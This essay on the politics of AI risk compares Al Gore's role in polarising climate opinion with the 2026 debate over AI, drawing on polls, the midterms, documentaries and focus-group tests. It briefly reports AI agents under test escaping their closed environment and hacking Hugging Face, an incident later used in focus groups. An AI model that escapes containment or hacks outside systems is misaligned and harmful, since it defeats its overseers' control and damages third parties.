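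Gore's campaign also had conservative allies in Newt Gingrich and Pat Robertson, though Gingrich later disowned the advertisement he had made. Republicans now hear one position on AI from Bannon and Hawley and another from Trump. In 2008 they faced a similar choice on climate between McCain and Inhofe, and within two years nearly all Republican politicians were closer to Inhofe. Trump has far more influence over Republican voters than Inhofe ever had, but Hawley and Bannon can attack technology companies in language Republicans already use, whereas McCain never managed to argue for emissions trading in such terms.

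The most prominent religious voice on AI is the pope, whom Fox News describes as pressing Silicon Valley to make AI serve the common good. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the statement on superintelligence. Conservative Catholics tended to see Pope Francis as less credible when he wrote about the climate, but by then their party had a settled position on the issue, and he contradicted it.

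### A film without a Gore

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in American cinemas in March 2026, is the closest equivalent to *An Inconvenient Truth* for AI. Its co-director and narrator, Daniel Roher, won an Oscar for a documentary about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Like Gore's film, it combines a technical subject with a personal story, in this case the birth of Roher's first child and the world the boy will grow up in. But Roher has never run for office, and most viewers would have no reason to know how he votes.

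Roher and his co-director interviewed more than 30 people, according to ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026), including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Musk agreed to take part but didn't turn up. Fox News' *'The AI Doc' Review* describes three acts, featuring first the alarmists, then the optimists, then the company heads. Fox's critic liked the film and called it a timely reality check. Fox treated Gore very differently in 2007, though one film review is a small sample.

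The complaint about *The AI Doc* came from people who wanted it to take a side. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) calls it an "unproductive both-sides documentary". ScreenAnarchy's critic found the approach frustrating on the surface but thought it reflected real uncertainty. Critics of Gore's film objected to its loaded language. Roher's film avoids that problem, but its message is vaguer.

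Very few people saw Roher's film in a cinema. It took about $1.3 million, which at $11 a ticket is about 120,000 people, compared with three or four million for Gore's film. It can hardly have moved national opinion in either direction. In October Roher and Tristan Harris, a campaigner who appears in the film, discussed it on the left-leaning news programme Democracy Now! (*The AI Doc*, 2026). Roher said he was "really scared", and Harris described an arms race between companies and countries. Viewers who learned of the film there would have heard about it from the left, just as most Republicans learned of Gore's film through coverage of Gore, but the audience was small.

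A second documentary, Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, played at the Tribeca festival in New York in June. In *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review*, Weitzman (2026) found it enlightening and ominous. The film hasn't produced a famous spokesman either.

### Attempts to attach a label

The usual insult for someone who warns about AI is "doomer". It is common enough that ScreenAnarchy's critic uses it neutrally for the pessimists in Roher's film, as opposed to the "accelerationists" who want to move faster. It is a criticism of people's judgement rather than their party. It fits Bannon as well as Hinton, so it gives a Republican no particular reason to think the warning comes from the other party.

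The word "woke" has linked AI to party politics. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. It was aimed at chatbots that officials thought had a left-wing slant and had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. But in October David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulations that would suit it. He had also accused the company of pushing woke AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing the things on which his company and the administration agreed.

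The worst quarrel came in February 2026, over a military contract. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "radical left, woke company". The dispute was about military uses of AI, not the risk of AI escaping control, but Trump had put a partisan label on the company best known for warning about that risk.

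The label doesn't seem to have changed many Republicans' minds, at least at first. Between June 2025 and June 2026, a period that included both disputes, the share of Republicans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI went from 50% to 49%, while the share of Democrats rose from 51% to 56%. If attacks on Anthropic had persuaded Republicans that worrying about AI was a left-wing habit, the Republican share should have dropped more. Perhaps most Republicans never heard about the contract. Democrats may have noticed it more, or may have been reacting to something else Trump did.

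The argument reached a much larger public in September 2026. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow its pace and let outside evaluators into the companies. Altman and Musk said they agreed (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, the Indian news agency ANI, September 2026). Within days Trump rejected the idea of guardrails, saying the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, Axios, September 2026).

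Two weeks later Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord that promises internal controls and an outside auditor (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). One of the companies was Anthropic, which Trump had told the government to drop seven months earlier.

That makes his cues confusing. In one month, a Republican who followed the news closely heard that AI needed no guardrails and that the president had just arranged some. Republican voters could still conclude from his remarks that calls for a slowdown are aimed at him, and the AP-NORC figures on speed are consistent with that. But there are no earlier AP-NORC figures by party to compare them with, so they can't show that his remarks changed anyone's mind.

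### AI in the 2026 midterms

In November 2026 Democrats won the midterm elections decisively and took control of the House. AI was a bigger issue than in any earlier American election, but most of the argument was over data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. People who live near them complain about electricity bills, water and noise, and someone can oppose a data centre for those reasons without ever having thought about human extinction.

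The groups that did fight over AI regulation were super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Another, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

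Each network had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, run Public First. The Guardrails Alliance, a newer group hostile to the industry, spent more than $1 million against the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and a similar sum against the Montana Republican Aaron Flint. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that both candidates lost. None of these groups wanted AI to become one party's cause.

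The most expensive fight was inside the Democratic Party. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's law on advanced AI and was running for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry defeated one opponent, but no leading candidate in the race thought worry about AI was overblown.

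The general election went badly for the AI industry. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Before the election, Altman had already said that the industry's political spending was clearly not working, and Brockman had backed out of giving another $25 million.

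Individual donors' giving was far more lopsided than the super PACs'. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Musk's spending on Texas Republicans at about $224 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, primarily to Republican campaigns. These sums, more than the $79 million that the AI super PACs spent altogether, showed voters which party the industry had chosen.

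Democrats campaigned on unease about data centres in the 2026 midterms. Gina Hinojosa did so and won the governorship of Texas, and Sherrod Brown used the issue to win a Senate seat in Ohio. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also took the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Afterwards Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, said the new majority had to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Republican voters could hear that as an attack on their own party's donors, whatever they think about AI.

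Republican campaigns also tied themselves to AI by using it. Campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on ads made with AI, over 90% of it to support Republicans, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). One ad for Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, put Sanders and three other left-wing politicians inside a Trojan horse marked "definitely not communism". The ad did not mention the dangers of AI, which may be why nobody has measured its effect on opinion about them.

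It is hard to tell how many votes AI changed. Just over half of voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their decision, but voters in exit polls can name as many major factors as they like. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of data centres voted Democratic, but that most Republicans opposed data centres too. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) found that people who opposed data centres in August were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for other differences between voters. Some of those people may have come to oppose data centres because the candidates they already liked did.

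Democrats also won in places where AI hardly featured, because the country had turned against the president's party. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters. The poll comes from Climate Power, an advocacy group with a stake in the result, but the advantage is still large, and it is a change from September, when voters slightly preferred Republicans on AI in general.

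Some Republicans think their party chose the wrong side. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works on technology, told Miller and colleagues that the message about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Carson expects candidates of both parties to criticize the technology industry in 2028. If Joynes's view spreads, Republican politicians could move towards Hawley's position, and the gap between the two parties' voters might close again. These politicians have a good electoral reason to move, which Republicans never really had on climate.

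But the Republicans who already supported stronger safeguards also did poorly. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that several Republicans backed by Public First's network lost, while the Democrats it backed did better. The most likely reason is a national swing against the Republican Party. There is no sign that voters punished these candidates for taking AI risk seriously, in the way many people think South Carolina's Republicans punished Inglis over climate. Whatever the reason, the new Congress has fewer Republicans who could warn their own voters about AI.

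## What does Gore's case suggest about who should speak on AI risk?

Gore's case suggests that people who warn about AI should try not to let one politician, or anyone with strong ties to a party, become the public face of AI risk. This would likely help only modestly, because Gore probably widened the partisan gap on climate by only a few points, and opponents strongly influence who becomes the face. In September 2026, Trump's allies were already trying to make Dario Amodei the face of AI risk. Finding well-known Republicans who will repeat the warning probably matters more than keeping Democrats away from it.

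### When a speaker can brand an issue

The climate evidence suggests that a speaker can tie an issue to a political party when four conditions hold at once. The table compares Gore's situation at the height of his fame with the situation for AI in late 2026.

| What gives the speaker this power | Climate change, 2006 to 2008 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One person dominates the coverage | Gore was in 57% of Fox's climate stories in 2007 and 17% of newspapers' | Several scientists, politicians and company heads share the role |
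| One party strongly dislikes that person | 72% of Republicans viewed Gore unfavourably | Many people have no opinion of the company heads |
| The other party's leaders send few or mixed signals | McCain wanted limits on emissions; Inhofe called warming a hoax | Trump rejects guardrails, then signs a voluntary accord; Hawley wants mandatory tests |
| Opponents gain by making that person the face | Critics of climate policy welcomed Gore as a target | Trump's allies are promoting Amodei as the face of "doomerism" |

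No one dominates the AI debate as Gore dominated the climate debate. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that in April 2026, 31% of 2,000 adults weren't familiar with the head of OpenAI, and another 24% viewed him neither favourably nor unfavourably. In 2002, only 6% of Republicans had no opinion of Gore. More people probably know Altman now, because he was in the news a great deal that summer, but he started out much less well known than Gore.

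A politician could still become as closely tied to AI risk as Gore is to climate change. On election night Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, said that tech titans were building bunkers while warning that their own AI risked human extinction. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that people have floated him as a 2028 presidential contender. If he won the nomination and made AI his signature issue, the first two rows of the table could change within a year.

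Dislike of the company heads doesn't follow the climate pattern either. The Harris Poll scores the reputations of the 100 most visible companies each year. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. So if the name of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, puts anyone off a warning, it may be Democrats.

Republican leaders are speaking out more forcefully on AI than they did on climate when the film came out. Trump called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Other Republicans disagree. The super PAC Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

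The most influential Republican therefore favours fewer rules on AI, which wasn't clearly true on climate in 2008. In Merkley and Stecula's estimates, hostile cues from Republican politicians raised Republican scepticism slightly more than the same number of cues from Democrats did. If AI works the same way, Trump could shift Republican voters' views whether or not the issue has a figure like Gore.

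### How opponents chose a face

*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo by a Trump political adviser that circulated in the White House in late September. The adviser attacks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time, and says it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser also names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. Amodei says he isn't a member, and Anthropic has been distancing itself from the movement.

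Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for slowing down, but Trump's allies singled out Amodei, who had fallen out with the administration. Musk and Altman would have been awkward targets because both had given money to Trump's side. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Amodei's politics and his focus on safety made him an easy foil. That opponents passed over people with much the same message is decent evidence that a speaker's political history matters. But Amodei had also made the argument for the longest time and in the most detail, so his history can't be the whole reason.

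Advocates don't choose which person their opponents present as the face of AI risk, but they can make that portrayal less convincing. A Republican who has heard Hawley and Bannon attack AI companies has some reason to doubt that only Amodei's friends worry about AI. Advocates can also avoid giving opponents material to use against them. Amodei has helped to fund Public First, which makes him a participant in elections as well as a source of warnings, even though the group backs candidates of both parties.

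The adviser mainly complains that the movement is strange, and people outside Trump's party agree. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe is "crazy" and "dangerous". Such an attack could make people in both parties take the warning less seriously, which would hurt the cause without widening the partisan gap. So far there is no sign that it has reached many ordinary voters, and it didn't stop Trump from signing his accord with Anthropic within a week.

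### How AI differs from climate change

Critics said Gore stood to profit from climate policy because he had invested in clean energy, but he had campaigned on climate change for decades before he made those investments. Amodei and Altman run companies that sell the technology they warn about, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked the industry to slow down.

When a company head says that his own product is dangerous, people can interpret it in opposite ways. They may think he is speaking against his interest, which should make him more believable, just as Republican senators were more believable when they corrected false claims about the climate. Or they may think he wants rules that his smaller rivals can't afford to follow, which is what David Sacks accused Anthropic of. Listeners will probably choose the interpretation that suits what they already think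 of the speaker.

Scientists also agree far less about AI than about the climate. In 2007 the IPCC called warming unequivocal. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at about 5%, and individual answers varied widely. An unpopular climate advocate could tell people to check with almost any scientist. Someone warning about AI can cite Hinton and Bengio, but an opponent can cite eminent researchers who disagree. A speaker's own credibility therefore probably matters more on AI than it did on climate, although nobody has tested this.

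Events are also moving much faster with AI than they did with climate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident like that can convince people of the risk without any famous speaker. It can also push politicians to take sides within days, as Trump did after Amodei's essay. On climate, the parties had moved apart over about ten years before the film opened.

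### Experiments with speakers on AI

Few experiments have tested who should deliver a warning about AI. Researchers have credited the same climate warning to named Republicans, named Democrats and scientists, but no published experiment seems to have done this for AI, so the rest of this section relies mostly on the climate results.

The largest related experiment used an invented politician. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about how AI and automation would affect the economy, and a control group read nothing. The researchers preregistered the experiment.

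In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points, the balanced one raised it by 4 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. People who started out hopeful about the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and those who started out gloomy responded more to the optimistic one, so the statements brought their views closer together.

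However, the statements didn't make people more willing to act. About 45% of the control group said they would sign an online petition on the subject, and reading an optimistic or balanced statement lowered that share by about three points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces people's willingness to mobilize. That conclusion is a bit strong, because the control group read nothing, so the experiment can't show whether the drop came from hearing a politician or from the arguments. The politician also had no party, and talked about jobs, not about losing control of AI.

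Focus groups in the summer of 2026 came closer to the real debate. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to a script. In July they heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

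In August the firm replaced the three names with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants hadn't heard about. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and people stopped dismissing the danger as fearmongering. But the firm also changed other parts of the script and gives no sample sizes or scores, so the idea is promising but needs a proper experiment. The conservatives' reaction is interesting because Republicans think better of OpenAI than Democrats do. People who trust a company may worry less about what it makes, even when its head tells them to worry.

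The same sessions suggest that advocates may not need to convince people that AI could cause a catastrophe. Participants supported six specific measures, such as federal tests of AI systems and a way to shut them down in a crisis, whether or not they feared catastrophe. Conservatives accepted these measures grudgingly, but liked them better than the general idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

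In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, 36% of voters called AI a big threat and only 8% called it exciting. The institute's *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* tested public figures' statements with the names removed. Voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. This shows that there is a message about AI that appeals to conservatives, but not whether Hawley's name would make it more or less persuasive.

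*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment on 2,142 Americans in which good news about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating AI. The experiment credited the news to a scientist or a journalist, neither of whom has an obvious party, so it can't measure the effect of a party label.

In another experiment, an attack on the messenger weakened its argument but left most of the effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. The chatbot was 28% less persuasive to those who first read a short message saying it was biased against their party. The messenger was a chatbot rather than a politician, and the subject wasn't AI, but the climate experiments had similar results.

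Musk is the one famous Republican donor who has warned about AI for years, but he may not be much help, because being on the political right doesn't guarantee that a speaker will be trusted. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), his warnings resonated with many people, though most didn't trust him to manage the risk.

### The argument among people who work on AI risk

AI Impacts makes the fullest case for avoiding a partisan spokesperson. Its history of environmentalism argues that the partisan split resulted from decisions about alliances and could have gone differently. Ronald Reagan supported the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-destroying chemicals, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. His administration also did a lot to create the IPCC. Most conservative think tanks had no public position on climate change until about 1996, and AI Impacts thinks environmentalists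 might have won some of them over. The Sierra Club, which had mostly stayed out of party politics, endorsed Clinton and Gore in 1992.

For AI, this suggests looking for prominent Republican allies now, while the issue is new, and designing policies carefully. AI Impacts blames part of the partisan split on climate on flaws in the 1993 energy tax and the Kyoto treaty, which would have been easy to attack no matter who had proposed them.

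The history probably exaggerates how free the choices were. It cites Britain's Conservatives as a party that kept supporting environmentalism. But in 2025 their leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the climate law that most Conservative MPs had voted for in 2008, even though nobody like Gore had led the British campaign.

A former environmental lobbyist, who worked in Washington from about 1990 to 2001, replied that the history was a useful start but left out important parts. The lobbyist had built coalitions with conservative groups such as the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and won some battles with them. By 2001 those alliances were breaking down because working with the other side threatened a group's reputation, fundraising and access to politicians. Conservative activists were also pressing lobbyists to conform. If that is right, environmentalists did look for allies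 on the right, but those allies gradually became too afraid to help. Advocates on AI can recruit Republicans but can't protect them from pressure within their own party.

Some people who worry about AI argue for famous partisans instead. One volunteer who has canvassed for candidates who favour AI safety found voters surprisingly willing to talk about extinction. Bernie Sanders has mentioned a 10 or 20% chance of extinction in interviews, and the volunteer thought it was important to see whether he could make the subject normal, because the left and some populists on the right respect him. Legislation on AI risk needs some public awareness, even though that awareness could make the issue partisan.

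*An Inconvenient Truth* brought attention to climate change, and Merkley and Stecula's estimates imply that a famous Democrat was worth having if he brought in a lot of new coverage. AI already gets a great deal of coverage, and two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said that it would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. A famous politician who took up AI risk now would add few articles, and would mainly change which politician appeared in them. A partisan spokesperson would therefore be less worth having on AI than on climate in 2006.

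Others think the messenger is the wrong thing to argue about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that authority figures have issued well-publicised warnings since ChatGPT came out, but there is little strong evidence that these increased public interest in regulation. It recommends against engaging people directly on the risk of extinction. The August focus groups partly support this, because a real incident worked better than a list of worried executives. But they also suggest that people will listen to warnings of catastrophe once they have a concrete example.

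### What each option would cost

The climate experiments best support using speakers from both parties, as Public First already does. But it is hard to find Republicans who will stay with the cause longer than Newt Gingrich did, because campaigning for AI rules now means contradicting Trump.

Pairs of speakers also have to stick to what both believe. Republicans and Democrats can agree on testing AI systems and protecting children, but their voters disagree about working with other countries. An advocate who mainly wants an international treaty might get a joint statement that doesn't mention one.

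Scientists such as Hinton and Bengio would start without a party label, but they could still lose their influence to attacks like Trump's on Anthony Fauci. Scientists also seem to lose credibility when they speak outside their subject, as climate scientists did when they talked about war. An AI researcher is a good witness on whether a system could deceive its makers, but a less obvious one on export controls or treaties. Few scientists are famous enough to get on the evening news, so relying on them would probably mean less coverage.

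Spokespeople could also stay out of elections, as Matthew Nisbet advised Gore to do in 2008. A scientist would lose little by doing this, but a movement would lose a lot. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that ten of the 17 candidates it backed for Congress won. They include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado. The sensible compromise is for different people to explain the danger on television and pay for campaigns, whereas Amodei does both.

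The last option is to accept that AI safety will be a Democratic issue and get as much as possible from the party. Democrats won control of Congress in November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), and some are eager to use it. Senator Ed Markey told Miller and colleagues that tech executives would need to plant new forests to supply the paper for all his subpoenas.

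Climate law shows what this option can achieve. In August 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, with no Republican votes and Vice President Kamala Harris breaking a 50–50 tie in the Senate. In July 2025 Republicans cut much of it back, with Vice President JD Vance breaking another 50–50 tie. They ended the tax credit of up to $7,500 for buying an electric car and set early deadlines for wind and solar projects to qualify for theirs, but kept credits for nuclear power and batteries.

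Much of the investment had gone to Republican districts. Some House Republicans had asked their leaders to keep the credits, but most of them then voted for the bill that cut them. Even so, three years of credits paid for factories and power plants that still exist. When Democrats tried to win Republican votes for cap-and-trade in 2010, they got no law. On climate, Democrats probably did better by acting alone than they would have by waiting for Republican support.

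One party acting alone would work less well on AI than it did on climate. Democrats passed the 2022 law through budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority of senators pass taxes and spending. Rules that make companies test their systems or report accidents are hard to fit into a budget bill, so they would need 60 votes. Leading the Future's spokesman made this point to Public First after the election. Trump could also veto any bill until January 2029. And if a later Congress repealed a limit on dangerous AI systems, the protection would end, whereas a wind farm keeps running after its tax credit ends.

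Democratic states can pass AI laws without any Republicans, and California and New York have. Congress could override those laws, and Leading the Future wants it to. A treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. In September 2022, a month after the Inflation Reduction Act, 21 Republican senators joined Democrats to ratify an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that phases down powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. American manufacturers wanted the amendment because they made the replacements, so goodwill between the parties wasn't the only reason it passed. But the vote shows that, even with climate policy identified with Democrats, the parties could still agree on a narrow measure that hardly anyone associated with Gore.

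Most advocates should probably have scientists explain the danger and politicians from both parties argue for particular laws, and should spend more effort on keeping Republican supporters than on adding famous Democrats. They should still accept a good state law that only Democrats support. This approach will be slower and less exciting than a campaign led by one famous person.

### Signs that the pattern is starting

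If AI becomes partisan the way climate change did, the partisan gap should widen first among people who follow politics closely, because they are the first to learn which side their leaders are on. The shifts that Pew Research Center found at the two ends of the political spectrum fit this, but Pew sorted people by ideology, not by how closely they follow politics. A better test would ask the same questions every year and compare the partisan gap among people who follow the news closely with the gap among everyone else.

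That takes large polls. In a survey of 5,000 adults, the most attentive third would be about 1,700 people, or roughly 850 from each party. After weighting, the margin of error on a year-to-year change in the gap between the parties would be about eight points, so a smaller change could easily be chance.

The choice of question matters too. If fewer Republicans called human control of AI very important while the Democratic share held steady, the label would have reached the central worry, and not just opinions about speed or about Trump. Pollsters could also ask people whom they associate with warnings about AI. Many people who reject climate science still associate climate warnings with Gore. If Republicans began to name one person far more often than any other, and to dislike that person, AI warnings would be tied to a disliked figure in the same way.

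*How New Issues Become Polarized* studies state legislators' early work on AI, when neither party had an established position on the subject and bills drew support from both sides. It lists several possible triggers of a partisan split, including rival definitions of the problem and the part of government that handles it. Data centres could set off both by turning AI into a question about energy and the environment, on which the parties already disagree. The Los Angeles Times reports that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want the government to minimise AI's environmental harm. People could therefore judge a warning about runaway AI by what they think of environmentalists.

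Republican politicians may give the earliest sign that AI risk is becoming partisan. On climate, McCain and many of his colleagues changed sides once a Democratic government had a bill to pass. From January 2027, Democrats will run the committees that write AI bills. If Republicans who have supported AI rules start taking their names off the bills, their voters are likely to follow.
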